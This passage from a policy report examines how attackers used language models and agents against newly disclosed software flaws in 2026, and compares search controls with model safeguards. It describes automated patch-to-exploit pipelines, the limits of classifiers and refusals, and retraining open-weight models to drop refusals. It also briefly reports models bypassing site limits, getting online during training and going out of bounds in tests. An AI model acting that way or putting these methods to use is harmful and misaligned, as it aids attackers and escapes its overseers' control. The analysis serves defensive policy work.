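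Old flaws also make up a large share in other counts. VulnCheck (2026) reports that 47.7% of the flaws first seen exploited in 2025 had CVE numbers from that year, so just over half had older ones. Cisco Talos found that 46% of the actively exploited flaws it tracked in mid-2026 dated from 2025 or earlier. But counting by calendar year exaggerates the flaws' age, since one numbered in December and attacked in January is classed as old after a few weeks.

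These figures all count flaws rather than attacks, and the share of attacks could be quite different. VulnCheck counts a flaw only in the period when somebody first sees it in use. A 2021 flaw that attackers had used every week for five years would not appear in the 2026 figures, which makes old flaws look less important than they are. But Help Net Security notes that the three flaws Mandiant met most often in its 2025 investigations were all zero-days from that year. Mandiant (2026) bases its figures on targeted attacks, where new flaws may be more common than in automated attacks on any computer connected to the internet.

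Many break-ins don't involve a software flaw. Exploits were the starting point in 32% of intrusions in Kutscher's figures and 24.6% of incidents in Rapid7's. Rapid7 traced a larger share, 43.9%, to valid accounts without a second login check, and attackers don't need to know about a recent flaw to use a stolen password.

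## What recorded attacks show about models and fresh information

Timing figures don't show whether an attacker used a model or where the model got its information. Investigators have published enough about several attacks in 2026 to attempt an answer. The useful details in each case are what new information the attacker used, how it reached the model, what kind of model it was, and how sure the investigators are that AI played a part.

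### PaperCut: a campaign four days after disclosure

In late August 2026, attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut, software that organisations use to manage printers, and used them as zero-days. On 31 August, four days after the flaws became public, someone launched a worldwide campaign with them. The attacker hit 440 PaperCut servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries, and at one point compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise, which records attacks on a large network of internet sensors, describes the campaign in *Agents Gone Wild*. The company had been watching one of the attacker's addresses since early July.

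The disclosure was too recent to be in any model's training data. The attacker used OpenAI's Codex, a commercial coding agent, together with an open-weight DeepSeek model. Details of the flaws almost certainly came from outside both models, through a search tool or from the attacker. The attacker also had a copy of the vulnerable software for testing, much as the models did in Anthropic's n-day study. To find victims, the attacker needed a current list of reachable PaperCut servers, which came from an internet scanning service and may not have passed through a model at all.

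GreyNoise states as fact that the attacker used AI to develop, test and use the exploits, but is less certain about the attacker's identity ("likely Russian-speaking"). Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, says only that investigators believe the campaign relied on language models.

It is harder to say how much the models contributed. Security researchers and the security company Huntress also used language models on the PaperCut flaws, and Riley reports that they had working exploits within a day of disclosure. That put defenders about three days ahead of the campaign, so the campaign's four days was not exceptionally fast. If any of the defenders' exploits became public before 31 August, the attacker's models may have adapted one instead of writing their own. Rohlf raised the same objection to the 2024 GPT-4 study. The original attackers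 also had a working exploit even before the disclosure.

The models may have helped more with the scale of the campaign than with the exploit. In one case the attacker went from initial access to control of an organisation's whole Windows network within minutes. But an ordinary script can also attack many servers in seconds, so the 26-second figure is not by itself evidence that the attacker used AI.

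### exploit_agent: following every patch

The PaperCut attacker worked from one disclosure, while a system called exploit_agent was built to work from new ones continuously. Google Threat Intelligence Group described the system on 16 November in the latest *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). It followed patch announcements for popular web applications, compared the old code with the new, drafted an exploit and ran it. According to Markovic, Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop".

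The new information was the patch, which the attacker's own software fetched and passed to the models. This counts as retrieval, but it didn't require a search tool from any model provider. The system was connected to several leading commercial models and to others that ran locally, where no provider could see the attacker's requests.

Google has very good evidence that the system existed, because investigators found it on a server its operator had left exposed. The operator appears to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and the configuration file contained Russian comments.

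There is much less evidence about how well exploit_agent worked. The server held data stolen from victims, but it also held tools for other ways of breaking in, so the data may not have come from exploit_agent. One comment labelled the keys for the commercial models "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)", which suggests an early trial. "Without a human" applies only to the steps between a patch and an attack, since people still had to build the system and pay for the models.

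Google's September and November reports are a poor guide to when autonomous n-day attacks began, because accounts of the September edition differ. In Riley's account, Google had not observed fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets, which the November finding seems to reverse. SecurityBrief Asia reports a narrower statement, that Google had not yet seen fully autonomous exploitation of zero-days. If that wording is right, the statement could still have been true in November, because exploit_agent works on flaws that already have a patch. Systems like it could also have been in use before September without contradicting the statement.

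### Why patched flaws might suit models

Google also gives a reason to expect more systems of this kind. Attackers may find it more efficient to use models on n-days than to search for zero-days, because the source material for a patched flaw is finite.

Test results largely support this. The typical fix in CyberGym was tiny compared with the program, so a model that starts from the fix can skip most of the search. The work is also easy to repeat, since every new patch presents the same kind of task. A system like exploit_agent can spend a fixed amount on each patch and give up on the difficult ones, whereas someone looking for a zero-day can't know how long the search will take or whether it will succeed.

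The advantage may not last, for two reasons. When any flaw would do, the newest models in CyberGym-E2E depended much less on being told about one, so searching for zero-days is getting easier too. A zero-day is also more useful to an attacker, because it works on every copy of the program, not only on those that nobody has updated. Markovic reports Google data showing that attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August 2026, almost three times the monthly average for 2025. That is one month's figure, and it doesn't show how many of the 22 involved a model. Still, Google's argument is better read as a claim about what is easiest for attackers now than as a forecast that they will stop looking for new flaws.

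### PHP2Shell: attacks before the patch

PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Two flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, had been in its code for years. In August 2026, an audit funded by OpenAI used an AI model to show that attackers could exploit them in practice. The maintainers prepared a patch under embargo, meaning that the people who knew about the flaws agreed to keep them secret until the patch was ready. Details leaked, and the maintainers released the patch on 21 October.

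CJ Moses, a chief information security officer at Amazon, reported that MadPot, the company's network of decoy computers, recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before disclosure. It came from an address associated with a commercial anonymity service. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, adds that Amazon does not know how the attacker got the information or whether the early attempts would have worked on a real system. More attempts followed in the hours before the patches were released, and they varied enough for Amazon to suspect more than one attacker.

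GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) supplies most of the other dates.

| Date in October 2026 | Event | Days from publication |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | PHP's maintainers reserve the CVE numbers | −9 |
| 17 | Amazon's decoys record the earliest known attempt | −4 |
| 21 | GreyNoise first sees related activity | Five hours before |
| 21 | Patch and CVE records published | 0 |
| 26 | CISA lists the flaws as exploited | +5 |
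| 28 | First confirmed success against a GreyNoise sensor | +7 |

The attacker behind the 17 October attempt may have learned of the flaws from the leak, in which case the attack depended on fresh information that wasn't public. Or someone may have discovered the flaws independently, perhaps with a model, as the auditors had shown was possible. That would have required no fresh information, because the faulty code had been public for years. The leak seems more likely, because the attempt came only five days after the maintainers reserved the CVE numbers, when people outside the project presumably knew about the fix. Neither explanation involves a published advisory that a search tool could have found.

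Plenty of information was public after 21 October. Proofs of concept appeared within hours, and attacks increased just as quickly. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by that evening.

Almost none of the attempts to exploit the PHP flaws seem to have worked. In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, dozens of experts told Greig (2026) on 23 October that no attempt had succeeded. The security company Sophos had reported a successful attack but then withdrew the report. Most of the public exploit code worked only under laboratory conditions, because a standard memory protection stopped it on real servers. Spencer McIntyre of VulnCheck called many of the attempts he had seen "garbage and nonfunctional". In connection with the PHP flaws, Markovic mentions that Google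 complained in November of a flood of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't".

McIntyre's team built an exploit that overcame the protection, and he said it was "far from trivial". Anyone could read the patch, but few people could turn it into an exploit that worked on a real server. ExploitBench found a similar gap between finding the patched code and exploiting it. The comparison is loose, because many of the failed attempts came from people running public code unchanged, and because an attacker with a working exploit would have had good reason not to use it on a random address that might be a decoy.

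Attackers got through within about a week. GreyNoise's first confirmed success came more than six and a half days after publication, and by 28 October it had recorded two successes and 209,276 attempts. These counts don't give a true success rate, because an attempt can succeed only against a sensor that runs the vulnerable software. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported, also on 28 October, that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and that the attacks had hit targets in four countries.

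In the PHP2Shell case, a model helped show that old flaws were dangerous, but the attackers' own use of models is largely unknown. The case also shows that time to exploit depends heavily on what counts as "exploitation". It is minus four days when measured to the first recorded attempt and about plus seven when measured to GreyNoise's first confirmed success. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher at Expel, told Greig that some companies use the word for targeted attacks by skilled groups, while others count attempts with code that doesn't work.

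### The May zero-day: no disclosure to retrieve

The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. According to the report, several well-known criminal groups planned a large-scale attack on a popular open-source administration tool. The exploit let an attacker who already had a valid password get past the tool's second login check. Google warned the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

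As with most zero-days, the flaw had no public description that a web search could find when the criminals developed the exploit. The relevant information was the vulnerable tool's source code, which was public. Its developer had built in a mistaken assumption about when to trust a user. Google considers leading models well suited to finding such logic errors because they can compare what a programmer meant the code to do with what it does. Traditional testing software mostly looks for crashes, which this flaw wouldn't have caused.

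Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it doesn't believe the model was its own Gemini. Part of its evidence is the style of the exploit, which contained many explanatory notes and was laid out like a textbook example. The exploit also included an invented severity score, which a person who knew the flaw was secret would have had little reason to add. The score is therefore a fairly convincing sign that a model wrote the code. Whether a model found the flaw matters more here, but the published evidence for that is weaker, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code.

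The same report describes some attackers who experimented with giving models a collection of more than 85,000 flaws that people had reported to a Chinese platform between 2010 and 2016. Google says such a collection can help a model examine code more like an experienced specialist. Zhu and colleagues' specialist agents similarly benefited from general documents, so outside text may help an attacker's model even when it is a decade old.

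APT45, a group associated with North Korea, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse different known vulnerabilities (CVEs) and check proof-of-concept exploits. Google thinks this gave the group a larger stock of exploits than it could practically have managed without AI. The useful information in this case was public, and the model mainly saved labour.

### Information from inside the victim's network

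Some attackers use models mostly after a break-in, when the information they need comes from the victim. ARTEX is an open-source system of AI agents designed for authorised security testing. According to Markovic, the FBI warned in November that attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors.

The evidence of AI use is unusually direct in this case. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's decoys received requests from ARTEX agents that contained the agents' own working notes from attacks on other targets. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, has to rely partly on behaviour. It lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials as common signs of AI use. The notice uses "Super Intelligence" for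 what other investigators call AI agents.

The speed of an attack is weak evidence by itself that the attackers used AI. Amazon saw attacks on React2Shell, a flaw in widely used website software, within hours of its disclosure in December 2025. It attributed them to groups linked to China and did not mention AI in its summary. The use of new credentials is more relevant to the value of live access. A password that an agent finds on a victim's computer is newer than any advisory, and the agent gets it by acting on the network, not by searching the web. Google says that the mechanics of these intrusions "remain the same", with stolen credentials and unpatched systems as the usual ways in. On this account, agents mainly add speed and scale.

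### Comparing the cases

| Case | New information | How it reached the model | Kind of model | Evidence that attackers used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 zero-day | No disclosure; public source code | Supplied or retrieved, or partly from training | Unknown, probably not Gemini | Google has "high confidence", partly from the style of the program |
| PaperCut, August to September | Disclosure four days earlier | Supplied or retrieved | Commercial (Codex) and open-weight (DeepSeek) | Strong: GreyNoise observed the attacker's activity |
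| exploit_agent, reported in November | Each new patch | The attacker's own software fetched it | Several commercial and local models | Strong for the system's existence, weak for its results |
| PHP2Shell, October | Probably a leak at first, then the patch and public exploits | Unknown | None identified for the first attempts | Weak: some public exploits came from models |
| ARTEX, from August | Passwords and other data from victims | Agents collected it during the attack | Varies with the operator | Strong: Amazon captured the agents' notes |

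Fresh public information clearly mattered for PaperCut and exploit_agent, since each began with a flaw that somebody had just disclosed or patched. It played no part in the May zero-day or the first PHP2Shell attempt. In none of the five cases is there good evidence that an attacker depended on a model provider's search tool. (What a control on search or on models would have changed in each case is a separate question.)

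Each attack happened only once, so these cases can't show how much either fresh information or model capability contributed. Nobody knows how the PaperCut attacker would have done without Codex and DeepSeek, or with the same models but without the disclosure. The group might have bought an exploit, copied one from a researcher, or attacked a week later. The other PaperCut exploits are the closest comparison, but the researchers who wrote them also used models and had the disclosure.

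OpenAI's logs would presumably show whether Codex searched the web for the PaperCut flaws or worked from text the attacker had supplied, much as transcripts did in MobileCybench. Provider records would not cover the attacker's use of the DeepSeek model if it ran on the attacker's own computer.

The recorded cases are also unrepresentative of attacks that involve AI. Investigators found exploit_agent because its operator left a server exposed, and they recognised the May exploit partly because no one had edited the model's writing. Google says that current attack systems "trade stealth for velocity", which makes them easier to detect. A careful attacker who used a local model to write one exploit and then removed its comments might leave no evidence that AI was involved. The recorded cases therefore probably make such attacks look more careless and more automated than they usually are.

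Nobody knows how many attacks go unseen, and even large monitoring networks can miss the start of a campaign. Amazon's decoys recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, while the earliest activity in GreyNoise's timeline is from the morning of 21 October. GreyNoise's counts start that day, which may explain some of the gap. But if the first attacker had not contacted one of Amazon's decoys, the earliest recorded use of PHP2Shell might have been only a few hours before the patch.

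## Controls on search and browsing tools

There is no good evidence that the attacker relied on an AI provider's search tool in any of the five recorded attacks. Search may still have helped in untraced attacks, though, and a provider can restrict a search tool much more easily than it can change a model. The provider can switch search off, replace live pages with a stored copy of the web, limit which sites a model reads, screen searches and results, or reserve live access for approved users and log what they do.

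### What the tools allow by default

OpenAI gives developers live search unless they ask for cached pages only. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes real-time search, available to every organisation whose administrator hasn't disabled it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, instead searches a snapshot of the web stored on its own systems. Google Cloud offers both ordinary Google Search (*Grounding API*) and a smaller, less up-to-date index for regulated industries such as finance and healthcare (*Web Grounding for Enterprise*).

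| Service | What a model searches by default | Restrictions a customer can add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Live web | Cached pages only; up to 100 permitted or 100 barred sites |
| Anthropic | Live web | No search; permitted or barred sites, but not both; a cap on searches |
| AWS | Stored copy of the web | Live pages need a separate permission |
| Google Cloud, ordinary | Google Search | Barred sites |
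| Google Cloud, enterprise | Part of the Google Search index | The smaller index is itself the restriction |

Customers apply search and browsing controls to their own models, usually to protect confidential data or keep unreliable sites out of the answers. An attacker with an account is also a customer and has no reason to choose strict settings, so the provider would have to impose them to limit misuse.

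### Switching search off or storing the web

In OpenAI's service for building agents, a model can search only if the developer includes the search tool, and OpenAI notes that asking for a search in the prompt doesn't turn it on. An agent that can run programs may also be able to reach the network through them, so a complete control has to block that route too. With both blocked, the model can't read current pages or contact a target itself.

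Blocking search and browsing tools considerably hinders defenders. Even the newest models have knowledge cutoffs at least five months in the past, so without live access they can't check advisories published that day. Attackers can still give a model documents by hand, as the researchers did in Anthropic's n-day study.

A stored index is a milder control. It keeps the model from contacting live websites while it reads, but it withholds recent information only if the stored copy is old. A provider could refresh its copy of a popular page every few minutes. OpenAI's description of its cached setting gives no maximum age for the pages, so they may be recent.

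According to AWS, when a page is missing from the model's stored copy, the model may notify the user that it is missing or answer from the best information it has. The second response is a risk for defenders because someone who asks about a flaw disclosed overnight might get a confident answer about an older flaw in the same product.

### Choosing sites and screening text

A company can use a list of permitted sites to restrict its model to advisories from the vendors whose software the company uses. This blocks exploit code posted elsewhere, but it also blocks independent analyses, such as GreyNoise's account of the PaperCut campaign, that defenders use to follow an attack as it unfolds.

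A list of barred sites is much weaker, because the same advisory may appear on the maker's site, in the CVE catalogue, in the news and on dozens of security blogs. Barring a large code-hosting site would hide many patches, but also documentation and code that programmers need every day. Anthropic lets customers bar only part of a site, which would reduce this loss. Standard search in Google's Gemini API doesn't support direct filtering by site, according to a reply on Google's developer forum to Tian_Zhh's *How to enable domain filtering in Gemini search grounding?*

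A provider could also screen each query before running it, or each page before the model reads it. In the documentation for their search tools, OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to describe any screen for newly disclosed flaws, though they may have one that they don't publicise. Anthropic's "dynamic filtering" is meant to remove irrelevant text, not to screen for such flaws.

Screening queries is difficult because an attacker and a defender may type the same CVE number. Suppose, for illustration, 10,000 people search for new flaws and 100 of them are attackers. A screen that stops 90% of the attackers and wrongly stops 5% of everyone else would block 90 attackers and 495 legitimate users. The share of legitimate users blocked would probably be higher than 5% when the queries are identical.

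Screening search results looks more promising because a filter could withhold working exploits and leave the advisories. But defenders would lose code they use to check whether their own systems are vulnerable, and attackers would still have the patches. *Patch-to-PoC* found that patches alone were often enough to produce an exploit.

### Permissions and logs

AWS requires a separate permission for access to live pages, which even its standard "full access" policy doesn't include. The customer's administrator grants this permission. A provider could run a similar system itself, giving verified defenders immediate access to new security pages and everyone else delayed access. But verification takes time, and small organisations or volunteers who maintain open-source software might never apply.

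Logging can help investigators after a search, though it doesn't stop the search. OpenAI lets developers retrieve the complete list of pages a model consulted, which is often longer than the list it cites. That record goes to the customer, but an investigation of the customer would need the provider's own records, which privacy terms can limit. Google Cloud's enterprise service doesn't log customer data, and Anthropic offers basic web search under its zero-data-retention terms, except with certain models. Search logs would also have missed the patches exploit_agent used, because its own software fetched them.

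### A seven-day delay

Suppose a provider adds pages to its index seven days after they appear. A flaw becomes public on day 0, and an attacker needs four days to turn the advisory and patch into a working attack. If the attacker starts on day *s* and has no other source for the text, the index delays the attack by

7 − *s* days, if *s* is less than 7, and otherwise by nothing.

| Attacker | Attack without the lag | Attack with the lag | Delay |
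|---|---|---|---|
| Starts on day 0, relies on the index | Day 4 | Day 11 | 7 days |
| Starts on day 3, relies on the index | Day 7 | Day 11 | 4 days |
| Starts on day 10, relies on the index | Day 14 | Day 14 | None |
| Starts on day 0, opens the advisory in a browser | Day 4 | Day 4 | None |

In the first case, the delay helps the tightly managed fleet from the earlier patching example a lot, because that fleet forces its last restarts on day 11. In the fleet with an 87-day median, exposure would fall only from 97% to 92%.

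The lag therefore matters only if the attacker acts within the seven days and has no other source. VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 give a rough idea of how often attackers act that soon. For 15% of the exploited flaws, the first attack came between one day and one month after publication, and only some of those attacks can have come in the first week. Leaving aside flaws attacked on the day of publication, a seven-day lag could probably have delayed the first attack on fewer than 15% of them. It might also have slowed later attackers, whom these figures don't count.

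Restricting a model's search tools is much easier than cutting an attacker off from other sources of the same information. Software makers publish advisories for all their customers, and the patch has to reach every computer that runs the software, including the attacker's. An attacker can copy an advisory into a model's input in a minute or two. The people most likely to depend on the search index are those who don't know which advisory to look for, and they are also less likely to be able to carry out the rest of an attack.

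Open-source software raises a further problem because a delayed search index can hide a security advisory but still contain the patch. In Anthropic's n-day study, the typical Firefox fix was public 19 days before its release, so an index with a seven-day lag would contain it 12 days before users received it. The attacker would still have to recognise it among many ordinary changes, since nothing would identify it as a security fix.

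Defenders who use the same index get the same delay. A company that relied on it for news of PaperCut would have read the advisory on day 7, three days after the worldwide campaign began. Most companies have other sources, but they have to keep up with every product they run, while an attacker needs to find only one useful advisory.

### The case for restricting search

Despite these weaknesses, search controls have advantages, including speed. A provider can change a search setting in a day, whereas a new model takes months. If attackers suddenly began to rely on AI search for a particular flaw, a search control might be the only control on an AI service that could take effect before most of the damage was done.

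Search controls can also be narrow and temporary. A provider could withhold only pages about newly disclosed flaws, and only until most systems had been patched. In 2025, CISA added fewer than five flaws a week to its list of exploited flaws, so restricting only those would be manageable. CISA lists a flaw only after it has been exploited, so this restriction could slow only the groups that attack later, though there can be several, as with the BeyondTrust flaw.

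Another argument, for which the evidence is mixed, is that a few companies may supply most of the web search that AI systems use, so an agreement among them would cover most of the market. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon all offer search with their models. However, AWS documents an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, using Amazon's search index, where a restriction that OpenAI placed on its own search tool would not automatically apply. Google's platform also accepts outside search suppliers, including Parallel and Exa (Google Cloud, *Grounding with Exa web search*).

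That makes at least six suppliers, whose market shares do not seem to be public. Some of them may buy results from the same underlying index, which would make supply more concentrated than the list suggests. Someone who runs an open-weight model can connect it to any search service, or to none. An agreement among the large providers would probably cover most ordinary users of AI search, but not necessarily most attackers.

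### Why two laboratories took their models offline

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each cut some of their models off from the live internet. They did this to try to contain the models, not because they had judged live search too dangerous for customers.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic ended live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions on data, but that the company found minimal real-world impact. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is also no longer standard in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests.

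Under OpenAI's rule, its most advanced models now browse a cached copy of the web during training. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change followed an incident on 20 September in which a model got online during a training run. OpenAI restated the rule in November as part of a wider safety policy. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that training stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

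Neither decision is evidence about misuse by customers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that research settings differ from customers' use of released models, partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also separates containment during research from protection against misuse after release. In late November, after both announcements, OpenAI's search tool for developers still used the live web by default.

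The training rule suggests that a cached web is good enough for much demanding work, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to offer customers a stored index. However, defenders often need information that a software maker announced the same day, which training tasks seldom require.

### What nobody has measured

The effects of search controls have rarely been measured directly, and no public study appears to show how much any of them reduces attacks or lowers a model's success rate on newly disclosed flaws. The likely effects described above are all inferred from tests of other things, recorded attacks and how the tools work.

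There is little evidence on whether the settings work as described. In *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, a developer's small set of tests, lists of blocked sites failed in every configuration tried. Most of the runs used the old GPT-4o model, and OpenAI's current documentation is newer than the tests, so the fault may no longer exist. The model also tended to add a year from its training period to searches it ran in 2026, so an old knowledge cutoff can make search less useful.

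The comparison of one model with and without search on the same recent flaws, which is still missing, would not be enough to judge a control. It would show the effect on an attacker who gives up when the search tool returns nothing. A third condition is necessary, in which search is restricted but the user supplies the advisory and the patch:

effect on a determined attacker = S(live search) − S(restricted search, documents supplied by the user)

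Suppose a model exploits 50% of the flaws in a test with live search, 30% with restricted search, and 48% with restricted search and supplied documents. The restriction would then lower the success rate by 20 percentage points for attackers who don't look up the documents themselves and by 2 points for those who do. Researchers could test defenders under the same conditions and record how long they take to find the right patch. If a restriction lowered determined attackers' success rate by 2 points and delayed every defender's patch by a day, it would probably do more harm than good.

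## Controls on models, and how they compare with controls on search

An attacker who can't find an advisory through a model's search tool can paste it into the model's input instead. Controls on the model itself still apply, because they cover the request no matter where the text came from. Providers train models to refuse some requests, screen requests with separate programs, check who their users are, and hold back their strongest models. Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

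### Refusals and classifiers

Refusal training adjusts a model's parameters so that it declines certain requests. A classifier is a separate program that checks requests or answers and can stop the work. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes both for GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, and warns that these controls may affect legitimate security work.

*ExploitGym* reports the clearest published result with safeguards on. With OpenAI's filters disabled, GPT-5.5 exploited the flaw it was given in 120 of 898 cases. With the default filters back on, OpenAI's system blocked every attempt. It blocked 88.2% of them before the model had used any tool, and in the rest the model got no further than examining the target.

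The researchers used an ordinary prompt that stated the task openly, so the result doesn't show how well the filters would work against someone who hid their purpose. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found a range of weaknesses in the company's classifiers, both before and after release. Those tests covered older models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and helped Anthropic strengthen the classifiers, but the findings suggest that any filter is unlikely to stop everyone.

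ExploitGym also can't show how precise the filters are, because a filter that blocked all security work would get the same perfect score. The filters blocked all of the researchers' own work, which was legitimate.

### Verified access

An attacker and a defender can make identical requests, and a classifier given only the text has to treat them alike. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) described OpenAI as moving from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets sensitive capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both now relax their safeguards for approved users.

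| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, reviewing code, responding to incidents, checking patches | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced flaw research, exploit validation, security testing | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations |
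| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users each |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each |

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the company's two tiers in August. Blue removes the classifiers from general-purpose models, and Red adds models trained for security work. The newest of these security models came out on 5 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that it went first to a select group of Red customers, with the rest of the tier to follow over the coming weeks. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) attributes the narrow launch to concern that the model could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands.

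Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, and introduces the three tiers for people who need more access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that customers don't need approval to review code or patch known flaws. The company aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It reviews each Specialized Access application with the US government and sets no target time for a decision. Extortion, mass destruction of data and several other uses remain banned in every tier.

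Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders without approval were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI measured these rates with an internal set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login check.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
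| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, so refusal training alone stopped almost all of these requests. In ExploitGym, by contrast, the models refused few tasks once the filters were off. How much each safeguard contributes evidently depends on the model and the wording of the task, which is a good reason to use both.

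Verification is harder for some users than for others. An individual researcher can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier, and a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block permitted work after approval. In MobileCybench, Claude Opus 5 often refused even though the account had approval.

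Attackers also have reason to steal approved accounts. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived access keys for Defense Access on 15 December.

Some newer safeguards protect against the agent more than against its user. Riley describes a test in which OpenAI gave its models a difficult task in an environment with other services that were easy to break into but out of bounds. GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. This should make approved testing safer, but it offers little protection against attackers, because they decide what is in bounds.

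### Limited release

A provider can also refuse to sell a model to the general public. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that secure important software. Cheng and colleagues explain that the company worried most about the model's ability to go beyond finding flaws and turn them into complete attacks.

Glasswing began with about 50 members and expanded to roughly 200. Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026) reported that members had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that a wider release would need very robust safeguards, which to the company's knowledge no AI developer had yet built.

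The strict limit, under which outsiders had no access to any Mythos model, lasted about two months. By 9 June, Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5 to the public. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Glasswing members received without the standard safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers pass riskier requests to a more restricted model. Since June, Anthropic has relied mainly on these classifiers to keep the underlying model's abilities from attackers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that existing members will move to the Specialized Access tier, so limited release has largely become verified access.

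Those two months gave some defenders a head start, but defenders still have to fix the flaws they find. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote about Glasswing that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### Removing knowledge from the training data

All the controls described so far depend on the provider keeping the model's weights private. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. A developer might therefore prefer to keep dangerous material out of the model's training data.

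In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with biology. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. They used a keyword list to identify suspect documents, and in one version they then used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless ones. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

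The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, with no visible loss of general ability. They also resisted relearning it when trained further on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models treated with earlier methods.

O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models an open-book test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The models answered the questions with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, which showed that they could still use the knowledge that filtering had removed. Another technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, stopped models from using the abstracts, but all the defences failed in the hardest combined test.

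Removing information about individual software flaws from a model's training data would achieve little. Flaws disclosed after the knowledge cutoff are already missing, and anyone can look up the older ones. Models can also use information supplied after training. In Anthropic's n-day study, Mythos Preview exploited 8 of 21 Windows flaws disclosed after its cutoff when it had the patch.

General skill at writing exploits is a better target for filtering, because an attacker can't get it from a patch. But O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small subset of documents. Exploit writing also draws on knowledge of memory, compilers and debugging, which appears throughout ordinary programming texts. Removing all of that would damage the model's ability to write and repair code. Explanations of attack methods would be a narrower target, but a user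 could supply some of them to the model. Giving Zhu and colleagues' agents a handful of such documents more than doubled their success rate on a single try.

*Deep Ignorance* doesn't show how far filtering training data could reduce a model's skill at writing exploits, because its models were small and only answered questions, while writing an exploit can take hundreds of steps. A similar experiment on exploit writing would be worth doing.

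O'Brien and colleagues add that a model with a search tool probably gives limited extra help with harmful information, because a person could use the same tool directly. This applies less to software flaws, because a strong model helps most with turning a patch into a working exploit, and few people managed to do that in the PHP2Shell case.

They also suggest that a provider could move sensitive knowledge from a model to a database that only trusted users' models can search. This would combine controls on the model and on retrieval. It could work for private collections of exploits or unpublished bug reports, but not for advisories that anyone can open in a browser.

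### Comparing the two kinds of control

| | Search controls | Model controls |
|---|---|---|
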